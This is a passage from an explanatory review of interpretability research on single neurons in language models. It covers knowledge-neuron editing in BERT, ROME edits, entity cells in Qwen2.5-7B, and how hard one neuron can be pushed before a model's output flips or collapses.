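Editing the determiner neurons changed probabilities a great deal but seldom changed which word BERT preferred. Before the edit, BERT preferred the correct determiner in 100% of the sentence pairs, and afterwards in 94.8%. On three similar sets of sentences, accuracy fell by between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. (These figures are for the neurons that the search selected, with no separate figure for each one.)

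Both results can be true given the probabilities involved. Niu and colleagues report changes of +208% for "that" and −158% for "those". They divide each change by the smaller of the before and after probabilities, so a decrease can exceed 100%. The probability of "that" roughly tripled, while the probability of "those" fell to about two fifths of its old value. Together, these changes shift the odds between the two words almost eightfold. But if BERT originally gave "those" 50 times the probability of "that", "those" would still be more than 6 times as likely after the edit.

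For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of editing methods, in which edits to knowledge neurons made the model give the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and the set of facts. This is a harder test than lowering the old answer's probability, because the new answer has to become more probable than every other candidate. Still, success rates below 50% give little support to the idea that the edited neurons store the fact.

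Switching off the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered". This word has no grammatical number ("scattered rioting" is correct English), but it usually comes before plural nouns. The probabilities of "any", "all" and "unified" also shifted, but less. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that the grammatical rule only approximates this pattern.

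### Patterns or knowledge

Niu and colleagues also asked whether an edited fact behaves like knowledge, and they set two requirements. The first, symmetry, is that a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also give Canada as the country whose capital is Rome. The second, synonymy, is that the change should survive replacing a term with an equivalent one.

They ran these tests on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which edits a layer's neurons together rather than one at a time. It adds a different multiple of the same new vector to each neuron's write vector. After one such edit, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with Canada and "Rome is the capital of" with Italy. Another edit changed the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer. The model then recommended a lawyer for a toothache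 but a dentist for tooth pain.

The same thing happened on larger sets of facts. At least 96% of the edits succeeded, but the edited models passed the symmetry test in only 24% to 25% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 33% to 34% for LLaMA-2 7B. To test synonymy, Niu and colleagues changed a person's field of work, for instance from philosophy to linguistics, and checked whether the model would call the person a linguist. GPT-2 XL did in 52% of cases and LLaMA-2 in 58%. The researchers conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, and that the final decision depends on the rest of the model.

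The low rate of changed answers rules out the strongest version of the knowledge-neuron idea, in which a few neurons contain the whole fact and the model cannot state it without them. It does not rule out a substantial contribution from these neurons. An eightfold shift in the odds is a large effect for so few neurons, and most answers stayed the same because BERT's original preference for them was larger than that shift.

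The same method also finds grammar, so it isn't specific to facts. This doesn't refute the idea that MLP layers store facts either, since they could store both kinds of association. A high score on "The capital of Ireland is ___" shows that a neuron helps produce the answer, but not whether its contribution is factual, grammatical or based on common word pairs.

The symmetry results are harder to apply to single neurons because ROME and neuron suppression are different interventions, and a failure of one doesn't necessarily mean the other will fail. The Rome example is also flawed because Rome is still the capital of Italy after the edit, so "Italy" is a correct continuation even if the model has fully learned the new fact about Canada. A model might also learn the two directions of a fact as separate associations, in which case changing one would not change the other, however precisely the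 first was located.

The remaining dispute is partly about the word "knowledge". Niu and colleagues use it for something that holds across reversals and synonyms. Probably no small set of neurons could meet that standard, because recognising "tooth pain" and "toothache" as the same complaint depends on other parts of the network. Most of Dai and colleagues' results need only the weaker claim that some neurons help a model express a fact in several wordings, and the experiments support that claim. The term "knowledge neuron" makes it easy to read too much into a drop in probability because it suggests the stronger claim.

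### Attribution in decoder models

BERT is small and only fills in blanks. Models that write text from left to right, called decoder models, have many more neurons, and researchers needed cheaper ways to score them. Yu and Ananiadou, in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, proposed a score that needs no gradients. Let r be the residual stream just before a feed-forward layer adds its output, and w the correct answer. The score of neuron i is

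log p(w | r + a_i d_i) − log p(w | r)

where p(w | r) is the probability of w if one converts r straight into token scores and skips all the later layers. The score therefore measures a neuron's direct effect, given everything the earlier layers have already written.

Scoring neurons by the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, instead of the probability itself, changes which neurons are selected. Yu and Ananiadou divided the path from the input vector to the final vector in Llama-7B into 60 equal steps and tracked the probability of the correct answer. The probability rose mostly in the last 20 steps, whereas its logarithm rose fairly steadily over the first 40. A score based on the plain probability picked neurons only from layer 23 onwards, but the logarithmic score also found useful ones from layer 17.

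One study tested GPT2-large and Llama-7B on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each question, it zeroed the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons. The average probability of the correct answer fell from 7.1% to 3.4% in GPT2-large and from 21.5% to 9.2% in Llama-7B. That is a large effect for ten neurons, given that GPT2-large has roughly 184,000 and Llama-7B has 352,000. However, the probabilities were low to start with, because a question qualified if the correct answer was among the ten most likely tokens and ahead of others of its type. In many cases the model may not have given the correct answer even with those neurons intact.

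Setting 100 MLP neurons and 200 comparable units in the attention layers to zero lowered the answer's probability by over 99% in both models. Zeroing the same number of random units lowered it by about 0.1%. Since two thirds of the chosen units were in attention layers, this supports the view of Niu and colleagues that MLP neurons are only part of the explanation.

Neurons with a strong direct effect also depend on earlier ones. Yu and Ananiadou call the late neurons that raise the answer's score "value neurons", and the neurons that activate them "query neurons". They scored each query neuron by the dot product of what it writes and what the value neuron detects. Zeroing the 1,000 highest-scoring query neurons in the early and middle feed-forward layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. Most query neurons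 did not favour tokens obviously connected to the answer, so a search for neurons that directly promote "Dublin" would have missed them.

As in the BERT study, these results come from groups of neurons chosen separately for each question. They show that a small share of a model's neurons can together be necessary for an answer, but they don't show that any single neuron is necessary.

### A neuron for saying a capital

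Arora and colleagues did test one neuron by itself. Their model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from Meta, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. They asked it 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and began its reply with "Answer:", so that the next token should start the name of a capital. (The two reasoning steps in these questions matter less here than the last one, from a state to its capital.)

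On the Dallas question, their attribution method selected 257 neurons. They picked out 23 by hand whose descriptions looked meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had generated these descriptions for every neuron in the model, using a specially trained language model (*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). Multiplying the activations in one group at a time by a suitable number changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

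Arora and colleagues took the neuron with the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23 (L23/N8079), which is labeled as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital (Austin), the state (Texas) and the city in the question (Dallas). Scaling this neuron alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state in "a majority of examples".

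The range of values makes this more informative than injecting an extreme value. Multiplying the neuron's activation by 0 removes its contribution, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles it. The activation is negative on these prompts, so it stays negative or zero throughout this range. If the neuron normally favours capitals, as its high attribution score suggests, the model should switch to the state's name when the activation is scaled down towards 0. That would mean the model normally relies on this one neuron.

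Arora and colleagues plot the probabilities as curves and describe the outcome only as a majority, without giving a count or listing the questions on which the answer held. They don't report the same test on a control neuron with an equally large write, or test the neuron on one-step questions such as "What is the capital of Texas?" The "Answer:" prompt may also affect the result. It forces the model to produce a name immediately, when Texas is already a strong candidate because the model has just computed which state Dallas is in. "Texas" would be much less likely as the next word in a full-sentence reply beginning "The capital of Texas is".

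### Why one relation neuron affects many facts

N8079 changed the answer from Austin to Texas, and did the equivalent for other states, so it can't be a store of one fact about Texas. The simplest explanation is that it favours capitals as a class. Suppose the stored vector for each capital's name is the sum of a part that all capitals share, g_capital, and a part of its own. Suppose the same is true of state names, with a shared part g_state. If a neuron's write vector d lines up with the shared parts but is nearly at right angles to the individual ones, then

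(e_Austin − e_Texas) · d ≈ (g_capital − g_state) · d

(e_Austin − e_Phoenix) · d ≈ 0

The neuron's direct effect on capital against state is therefore about the same on every question where it is equally active, and it has almost no effect on which capital wins. (N8079 has later layers after it, so some of its influence is probably indirect, but the same reasoning applies if those layers treat capitals alike.)

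Even so, losing this contribution changes the answer only when the contribution is larger than the capital's lead over the state's name. That lead varies by question, which may be why N8079 changed most of the 50 answers but not all.

*ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, provides separate evidence of neurons that work at this level. It automatically groups neurons and describes what each group does. On the state-capital questions, one group lowers the scores of full state names such as "Arkansas" and "Wisconsin", and another raises the scores of state names and multi-word capital names. Because the descriptions are generated automatically, they are best read as hypotheses, but they fit a model that first determines what type of name to give.

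Overlaps between facts also suggest that a typical answer draws on some neurons that serve its whole category and many others that don't. In BERT, two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, while two facts with different relations shared only 0.09. Yu and Ananiadou looked for neurons that ranked among the top 300 on more than half the questions with a given type of answer. About 28% of value neurons did so in GPT2-large and 14% in Llama-7B.

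When several facts share a neuron, it is difficult to change one without affecting the others. Removing a neuron that promotes capitals to erase "Dublin" would also weaken "Paris" and "Madrid". Dai and colleagues tried editing weights both to update individual facts and to erase whole relations. Shared neurons are much better suited to erasing relations.

A drop in the correct answer's probability does not by itself show that a neuron holds a particular fact. If switching off a neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin", the neuron may link Ireland to Dublin, or it may favour capital cities in general. Measuring the margin between Dublin and another capital would distinguish these explanations, because switching off a neuron that favours all capitals equally would leave that margin unchanged. Arora and colleagues compared Austin with Texas and Dallas but not with another state's capital, so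 their results don't show whether N8079 favours Austin over Phoenix.

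## Neurons tied to one person, place or thing

A neuron that favours capitals as a class doesn't distinguish Austin from Phoenix, so the model also has to identify which state the question is about. That process begins much earlier, at the tokens of the name. Yona and colleagues searched Qwen2.5-7B for entity cells, which respond to a single entity regardless of the question about it. They then tested whether the model needs these cells to recall facts about the entity.

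The paper's title alludes to an old joke in neuroscience, which Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) retells. In a 1969 lecture at MIT, Jerome Lettvin described a fictional neurosurgeon who deleted the one cell that coded for a patient's mother, and with it all memory of her. The surgeon then went looking for "grandmother cells". Later recordings made the idea less absurd by showing that some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, respond to one concept across very different images. But Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Observation to Intervention* that researchers have seldom been able to manipulate these neurons selectively, and they warn against reducing a concept to one cell. In a language model, anyone with the weights can delete a single neuron and repeat the experiment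 under identical conditions.

### Scoring neurons for consistency

Yona and colleagues took 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. To find a candidate neuron for each one, they used prompts like "The origin of Barack Obama", with attributes from a list of 100 that also includes "founder" and "market share". They recorded every neuron's activation a at the entity's token and standardised it:

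z = (a − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 general prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The stability score is then

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

over the prompts about the entity. (Both formulas also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) The neuron with the highest S becomes the entity's candidate.

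The team used two prompts per entity. Suppose neuron A has z values of 9 and 11. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1, so S = 100. Neuron B, with values of 2 and 18, has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, so S = 12.5. Neuron B rightly ranks lower because its activation depends heavily on what the prompt asks.

Neuron C has values of 1.99 and 2.01. It responds far less to the entity than A does, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so S = 400 and it ranks first. Among half a million neurons, some will have two nearly equal values by chance. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that using two prompts can make results for individual entities unstable. Squaring the mean also discards its sign, so a neuron whose activation drops far below its baseline at "Obama" can score as highly as one whose activation rises.

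For 198 of the 200 entities, the top neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers (layers 0 to 5). About 60% of the top neurons were in layers 1 and 2. The two exceptions were the titles "Power" and "Saw", whose top neurons were in layers 22 and 27. Neither neuron passed the later causal checks.

The paper notes that nothing in the architecture forces this concentration. The score may encourage it, though. In the first few layers, attention has mixed in little of the surrounding text, so a neuron's activation at "Obama" varies less between prompts, and low variation raises S. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same score picked deeper and more scattered neurons in four other model families. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) provides separate evidence that models represent entities early. It examined how well the internal vectors of five models group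 mentions of the same entity and separate mentions of different ones. The models scored between 0.66 and 0.9 on measures similar to precision and recall, and the entity information occupied a small set of directions in early layers. But many neurons could be writing those directions, so the finding supports the location of entity cells more than the idea that one is enough.

### Reversing the Obama neuron

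The candidate neuron for Barack Obama was neuron 10941 in layer 2 (L2-N10941), one of half a million in the model. Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor that they lowered from 1 to −3 in 20 steps, and measured recall of facts about Obama and Donald Trump. The unmodified model scored 1.0. At −3, recall fell to 0.123 for Obama but only to 0.996 for Trump.

However, a factor of −3 reverses and triples the neuron's contribution instead of just removing it. Recall might collapse because the model normally relies on this neuron, or because the reversed vector overwhelms other neurons that would have identified Obama without it. The 0.123 figure is compatible with both explanations.

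Trump is a useful control because he is also a US president and the model's stated facts about him stayed intact. But we would see the same result if the neuron represented the surname "Obama" rather than the person, so Michelle Obama would be a stricter test.

Across the 200 entities, 131 candidate neurons passed the automated checks that Yona and colleagues used to label them trustworthy. The checks included a strong response to negative ablation, a position in an early layer, and safeguards against general collapse of the output. Candidates for places passed more often (56 of 82) than those for people (26 of 48), and none of the 16 candidates in layer 0 passed. Because the checks included layer position, 131 isn't purely a count of causal effects.

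### Supplying an entity that the prompt leaves out

The injection experiment tests whether one neuron can stand in for a name. It works like this:

1. Take a question such as "Where was Barack Obama born?" and replace the name with X.
2. In the layer that contains Obama's neuron, set all the neurons at X to their average activations over many entities. The model then processes X as a generic entity.
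3. Change one neuron's activation to m + α(v − m), where m is its average over entities, v is its activation when the prompt names Obama, and α is the dose.
4. Run the remaining layers and check whether the first token of any accepted answer is among the five most probable next tokens.

A dose of 1 gives the neuron the activation it would have had if the name were present. The team tried nine doses from 1 to 200 and kept the best one for each entity. With m = 0.1 and v = 2.1, a dose of 16 sets the activation to 32.1 and a dose of 200 sets it to 400.1, which is far outside the neuron's ordinary range.

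The main test used 109 questions that the model could already answer, by the same top-five standard, when the name was present. Injecting the matching neuron brought a correct answer into the top five for 69 of them (63.3%). Using the average entity on its own did so for two (1.8%), as did injecting a different entity's neuron.

These controls rule out some trivial explanations. The average-entity result shows that guessing almost never worked here, although a model can often guess the answer to a question about an unknown person (for example, "politician" as an occupation). The wrong-entity result shows that forcing any entity's neuron isn't enough either, provided those injections had the same choice of nine doses. The gap between 63.3% and 1.8% is too wide for the choice of dose to explain much of it.

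Adding more neurons made almost no difference. Of the full set of 131 entities, injection succeeded for 74 with one neuron and 75 with five. If an entity's identity were spread evenly over its five top-ranked neurons, the other four should have helped more.

None of this means that the neuron contains the facts. Its write vector is the same whether the question is about Obama's birthplace or his party, so the later layers have to produce the specific answer. Yona and colleagues accordingly describe entity cells as access points that lead the model to knowledge distributed over other components. This is a different claim from the one about knowledge neurons, where a neuron was supposed to help express one particular fact. (The paper also includes an attempt to change the name of Obama's spouse, but with a learned vector instead of this neuron alone.)

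### How many entities "most" covers

According to the paper's abstract, activating a single neuron is enough to recover correct knowledge "for most entities". To count entities, Yona and colleagues used a different standard from the top five. They divided the answer's probability after injection by its probability when the prompt contains the real name. An entity counts as a success if this ratio is at least 0.30, and at least 0.05 higher than the ratios for no injection and for a wrong entity's neuron. If the model gives "Hawaii" a probability of 0.60 when the question names Obama, injection without the name has to produce a probability of at least 0.18.

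The 109 questions concern 79 entities, and 41 of them succeeded, which is 52%. Among all 131 entities whose neurons passed the checks, 74 succeeded, or 56%. So "most" is accurate for both groups, but only just, and both exclude the 69 entities whose candidates failed the checks. As a share of the 200 entities that the study began with, 74 is 37%. (Some of the excluded 69 might have succeeded too, so this is a minimum.)

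The larger group did better, which is odd because it includes entities that the model knows less about. The extra 52 entities apparently lacked a question that the model could answer even with the name present, yet 33 of them (63%) counted as successes. This may be because success is measured as a ratio. If the correct answer has a probability of only 0.002 with the name present, injection needs to produce a probability of just 0.0006 to pass the 0.30 threshold. Since the model hardly expressed such answers in the first place, the smaller group's result, 41 of 79, is the better guide to how often one neuron recovers usable knowledge.

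### Words or identities

To test whether these neurons recognise an entity or only a string of letters, Yona and colleagues ran their search on different forms of the same name. Misspelled and rephrased versions of "Barack Obama" led to L2-N10941 again. "FBI" and the bureau's full name both led to L2-N11955, and "Paris" written in several scripts led to L1-N231. The misspellings are weak evidence that a neuron recognises the entity, since they share much of their text with the original name. The other two cases are stronger evidence, because "FBI" shares no words with "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a name in another script has entirely different tokens.

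These neurons evidently respond to something more abstract than spelling. That could still be the meaning of a word and not the identity of one particular thing. In the paper's list of neurons, the 200 entities have 197 different ones, because three pairs of entities have the same neuron:

- Madrid and Atlético de Madrid (L2-N10473)
- Troy and Helen of Troy (L2-N17460)
- Japan and the Empire of Japan (L1-N7726)

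Each longer name ends with the shorter one. The Japanese pair is arguably one country at two times, but Madrid and the football club are clearly different things. L2-N10473 passed the causal checks for both, so reversing it disrupts recall about the city and about the club. A neuron for the word "Madrid", in any spelling or script, would produce the same result. However, names that end in the same word don't always share a neuron. Mexico and New Mexico have different ones, in layers 1 and 4.

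Film and television titles raise the same doubt. The neurons for *Cars*, *Up*, *Frozen*, *Friends* and *Seven* all passed the checks, but a prompt like "The history of Cars" doesn't indicate the film, so the search could have found a neuron for the ordinary word. Reversing that neuron would still lead to wrong answers about who directed *Cars*, because the model could no longer process the title properly. Passing the suppression test therefore doesn't prove that a neuron represents the film.

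Models also put words together in their early layers. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, often splits a word into pieces, and the model has to recombine them before it can use the word's meaning. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that have their own token and fed them to Llama 2 7B both whole and in two pieces, such as "po" and "or" for "poor". They compared the model's late-layer vectors for the split and whole versions of each word. Attention in layer 1 carried information from the first piece to the second, and the feed-forward part of layer 1 combined the two. When they zeroed the output of that feed-forward part at the second piece, the similarity between the vectors dropped from 0.95 to 0.78. Doing the same in any layer after layer 3 left the similarity above 0.93.

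In the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined, this assembly took place mainly in the first 6% to 30% of layers. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B are the first 21%. The overlap is only suggestive, because their experiments tested ordinary words and whole feed-forward layers, not names or single neurons. But a model has to assemble "Barack Obama" from pieces too, and when a name nearly always refers to the same person, it may be hard to separate recognising the name from identifying the person.

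### An earlier search for neurons that carry a whole person

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already tested a similar idea in *Fact Finding* (2023), which studied how a language model gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport. Their simplest hypothesis was that some neurons detect a combination of tokens, such as "Michael" followed by "Jordan", and output everything the model knows about that person. If so, the neurons that matter for one fact about Jordan should matter for all the others.

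The Google DeepMind team collected nine facts the model knew about Jordan. At the "Jordan" token, they set each neuron in layers 2 to 6 to its average value, one at a time, and recorded how the log-probability of each correct answer changed. For almost every pair of facts, the neurons' effects on one fact were nearly uncorrelated with their effects on the other. The exception was the year Jordan entered the NBA draft (1984) and the year of an Olympic appearance (1992), perhaps because both answers are years. Plots of the individual effects showed no hidden pattern either, so the team found no sign of a neuron that all nine facts depended on.

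This doesn't necessarily contradict the Obama result, because the DeepMind team removed each neuron's usual contribution, while Yona and colleagues reversed and tripled it. The two studies also used different models, and one person is a small sample. Together, they give good reason not to assume that removing L2-N10941 would make Qwen2.5-7B forget Obama.

The clearest single neuron in the DeepMind study, L5N6045, represented a category. It was more active on baseball players than on other athletes, and setting it to its average raised the model's prediction loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559, so the choice of replacement value again made a big difference. Even this neuron had other triggers, such as the word "External" in "External links" in Wikipedia text.

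One of the Google DeepMind measures could help settle whether entity cells detect words or people. For a neuron's average activation E, it is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other Jordans) − E(other Michaels) + E(neither name)

A neuron that responds only to the full name, at strength 1, scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A neuron that responds equally to everyone surnamed Jordan scores 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. The DeepMind researchers applied this measure to neurons that directly influenced how the model retrieved the sport. For the median neuron, only about 23% of the score arose in the neuron's own activation function, so most of the combining had already happened in earlier layers. The same test on L2-N10941 would compare its responses to Barack Obama, other Obamas, other Baracks and people with neither name. A result near zero would suggest that the neuron responds to the surname.

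### The same search in other models

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba trained further to follow instructions, the search found the same neuron as in the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression checks. This further training evidently leaves most entity cells in place. The result is only weak evidence about whether a different model would develop them, because the Instruct version starts from the base model's weights.

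In Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same company, the candidate neurons were again mostly in early layers, but their causal effects were weaker. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so Yona and colleagues presented one between London and Paris instead. Because they chose this pair for its cleaner separation, it can illustrate the effect but can't show how common it is.

Results outside the Qwen models were weaker still. The table gives the outcome for four other models, all starting from the same 200 entities.

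| Model | Neurons that passed the checks | Successful injections | Same neuron for different forms of a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 of 37 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 of 40 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 of 40 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 of 33 | 30% |

These injections used each entity's five top-ranked neurons, so success with a single neuron may be rarer. OLMo's rate of 62% is slightly higher than the 57% for Qwen2.5-7B with five neurons, but far fewer of OLMo's neurons passed the checks. Reversing them also reduced recall for the control entity, so the effect was less specific.

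In Llama-3.1-8B, the top neuron stayed the same across different forms of a name more often than in the other three models, but injection worked for only an eighth of the neurons that passed the checks. A neuron can respond reliably to an entity without being able to stand in for it. The search score measures only the response, so a high score in a new model is weak evidence that the neuron controls anything.

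Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data could explain why the effect is clearest in Qwen2.5-7B, but they did not test this. All the results also come from one dataset and from well-known entities. Layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B contain 113,664 neurons, while English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so most of the entities it covers can't have a neuron of their own in those layers. If dedicated neurons exist, they are probably limited to names that occur very often in the training text, and the model must identify an obscure village or a minor novelist in some other way.

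### The right fact or a general association

When an injection raises "Hawaii" into the top five, the model may have retrieved Obama's birthplace, or it may have become more likely to produce any word associated with Obama, regardless of the question. The wrong-entity control doesn't separate these possibilities, since injecting another entity's neuron would make words associated with that entity more likely. Scoring only the first token makes the possibilities even harder to tell apart.

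Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, measured this distinction for changes to many neurons at once. In one example, they replaced the software name SLIB with JDeveloper, whose developer is Oracle Corporation and whose programming language is Java. They recorded how the replacement changed the model's internal vectors in a question about one of these properties, added that change to a question about the other, and scored complete answers. If the transferred change conveys the entity properly, the developer question should shift towards Oracle and the language question towards Java. If it conveys only a general association, both might shift towards Oracle.

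In Llama-3.2-1B, predicting the shift from the transferred change gave 49% less error than predicting no shift. Most of this improvement came from the part of the shift that both questions shared. For the part specific to each question, the error was 11.4% larger than when predicting no shift. Larger models did better, and the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models passed the tests of the question-specific part on one set of new entities.

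Qwen2.5-7B is in that larger range, so its entity cells may well convey more than a general association. But Chen and colleagues transferred changes to whole vectors at half the model's depth, and those vectors carry much more information than one early neuron can. A direct test would inject L2-N10941 into two questions, one about X's birthplace and one about X's spouse, and compare the scores of "Hawaii" and "Michelle". If the neuron identifies Obama to the later layers, "Hawaii" should score higher on the first question and "Michelle" on the second.

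## How hard one neuron can push before the text breaks down

Yona and colleagues forced entity cells to up to 200 times their usual response to a name. The size of this push depends on the lengths of the neuron's write vector and the residual stream vector it is added to. Small changes to one neuron tend to have small, predictable effects. Larger changes can switch a model to a different behaviour, and beyond a certain size they reduce its output to repetition or nonsense.

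### Small changes

In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) picked neurons at random and shifted their activations one neuron at a time, by amounts from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2. At each step, they recorded the probability of the correct answer to a factual prompt. They tested seven models, from BERT to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using prompts with one-token answers that the model already got right, such as the name of Japan's capital.

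For shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the probability usually changed almost linearly with the shift. Zhao and colleagues called a neuron linear if the correlation between the shift and the change in probability was at least 0.95, ignoring its sign. In six of the models, between 92% and 97% of neurons met this standard. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest entity cells, where only 65% did.

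Their explanation is that any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, which is also why gradient estimates work for small changes. But a neuron can pass the linearity test perfectly while having almost no effect, such as moving the probability from 0.8000 to 0.8001. The slopes were much smaller in the Llama 2 models than in BERT, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to BERT being a smaller network, where each neuron has more influence. Roughly half the neurons made the right answer more likely when turned up, and the other half made it less likely.

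An exploratory experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, suggests how much an ordinary neuron can do. The experiment changed one neuron in layer 18 at the last token of the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Adding between 0.25 and 2 to the neuron's activation increased the lead of "Austin" over "the" by about 0.1 to 0.15 logits. If two candidates each start at 50%, a change of 0.15 logits raises one of them to just under 54%. Much larger changes in either direction reduced Austin's lead, so the effect was no longer linear.

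### Measuring a push against the residual stream

An activation of 20 means little by itself, because write vectors and residual streams vary in length. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, proposes a common scale. Let r be the residual stream at the neuron's layer and v the neuron's write vector, with lengths ‖r‖ and ‖v‖. Adding t to the activation changes the stream to r + tv. Liu defines the budget as

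B = ‖r‖ / ‖v‖

which is the value of t at which the addition is as long as the stream itself. The relative dose is g = t/B.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle, and Liu found that this held for most write vectors and the streams they joined. So r and tv form the two short sides of a right triangle, and the new stream is the long side, with length √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²). The alignment is the cosine of the angle between the new stream and the write vector:

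alignment = t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²) = g / √(1 + g²)

It is 0 when the stream has no component in the neuron's direction and approaches 1 as the neuron's contribution becomes much larger than everything else in the stream. Liu's measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places.

Direction matters here because each later layer normalises the stream before using it. Turning the stream towards v therefore changes the input to every later layer, while doubling the stream's length does not. Length still has some effect, because later layers add outputs of roughly their usual size, which can't turn a longer stream back as far.

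As an invented example, suppose ‖r‖ = 50 and ‖v‖ = 1, so the budget is 50. Suppose also that the behaviour flips at an alignment of 0.3 and the text breaks down at 1.5 budgets.

| Added activation | Relative dose | Alignment | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | An ordinary activation, no flip |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.30 | The behaviour flips |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | The addition is as long as the stream |
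| 75 | 1.50 | 0.83 | The text collapses |

If the neuron's activation in ordinary text is 5, the flip needs about three times the most the neuron contributes on its own. Negative ablation with a factor of −3 would also be strong enough, since it moves the activation from 5 to −15, a change of 20, while removing the neuron changes it by only 5.

Real neurons are consistent with this. Even those Liu selected for responding to the behaviour in question mostly had a natural alignment close to 0, although a few with strong activations and small budgets reached 0.24 or 0.36.

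The example also shows how a neuron can be linear in Zhao and colleagues' test and still cause a sudden flip. Their shifts of up to 2 would give an alignment of at most 0.04 here, far below 0.3. In a real model the comparison depends on the layer, because the stream's length varies roughly tenfold across layers. An activation that has a mild effect in a late layer can overwhelm the stream in an early one, so experiments that use the same value in every layer may wrongly class some neurons as merely destructive.

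### Where the text collapses

To find the point of collapse, Liu raised the dose on random neurons in eight models until the text became repetitive. Liu counted text as collapsed when fewer than 30% of its two-word sequences were distinct.

The average collapse point was between 1.37 and 1.79 budgets in seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, but only 0.31 in Gemma-3-4B. Liu attributes Gemma's earlier collapse to the fact that almost all the length of its residual stream lies in a single dimension. The other dimensions, which the model uses for most of its computation, are small by comparison, so a write that is short relative to the whole stream can still swamp them.

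A neuron can control a behaviour only if the behaviour flips at a lower alignment than the one at which the text collapses. Liu calls this the control-window law but acknowledges that, as written, it is close to a definition. The law gets its scientific content from the further claim that one can estimate both points before intervening on the neuron. Liu estimates the collapse point from the lengths of the vectors and an average for the model family. The estimate of the flip point is cruder and depends mainly on the kind of behaviour. It is about 0.3 for switching language or arithmetic operation and higher for some others.

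Finding the flip also requires checking that the output still makes sense. A model stuck repeating a few Chinese characters would pass a simple test for a switch to Chinese. The two-word measure doesn't work for Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so Liu measured the variety of characters instead. No measure of repetition can detect output that stays fluent but drifts away from the question.

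### A neuron that turns addition into multiplication

The clearest case is neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B (L19/F13312). When Liu pushed it hard enough in the negative direction, the model completed "3+4=" with "3×4=12". This change began at an alignment of about 0.3, and the output started to break down at about 0.75.

The model still calculated the product correctly, so the neuron evidently changed which operation the model performed, while the rest of the network did the multiplication. Across the 13 doses Liu tried, the earliest the product appeared was the eighth token, so an experiment that scored only the next token would have missed this change.

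Liu repeated the test with ten random neurons from the same layer, matched so that the same dose turned the residual stream equally far. The model still added normally in all ten cases. This is a much better control than matching only the length of the write vector, but the sample is small. With no successes in ten, the 95% interval for the share of the layer's neurons that have the same effect still extends to 28%.

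### A neuron that changes the language

Neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B (L25/F347) made the model answer English questions in Chinese on all 12 test prompts. The effect persisted when the prompt told the model to answer only in English. Ten random neurons with matched budgets did not have this effect.

At alignments from 0.28 to 0.70, the reply was in Chinese from the first token. At 0.20, it switched from English to Chinese only at about the 96th token, and below roughly 0.18 it stayed in English.

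The two neurons' effects also differed in how often they persisted after Liu stopped pushing. The model continued in Chinese in 83% to 100% of cases, while the switch to multiplication persisted in only 8% to 33%. The language neuron need not have stayed active, because the model also continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts when Liu gave it a Chinese opening and no injection. The existing text was enough to keep the model writing in Chinese, so a brief push to one neuron can affect a long stretch of output.

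A third kind of neuron, in Qwen3.5-2B, made the model call every simple sum "mathematically impossible". This required an alignment of about 0.6. The reply had the same form whatever the numbers were, which suggests that the neuron triggers a stock response without changing the model's knowledge of arithmetic.

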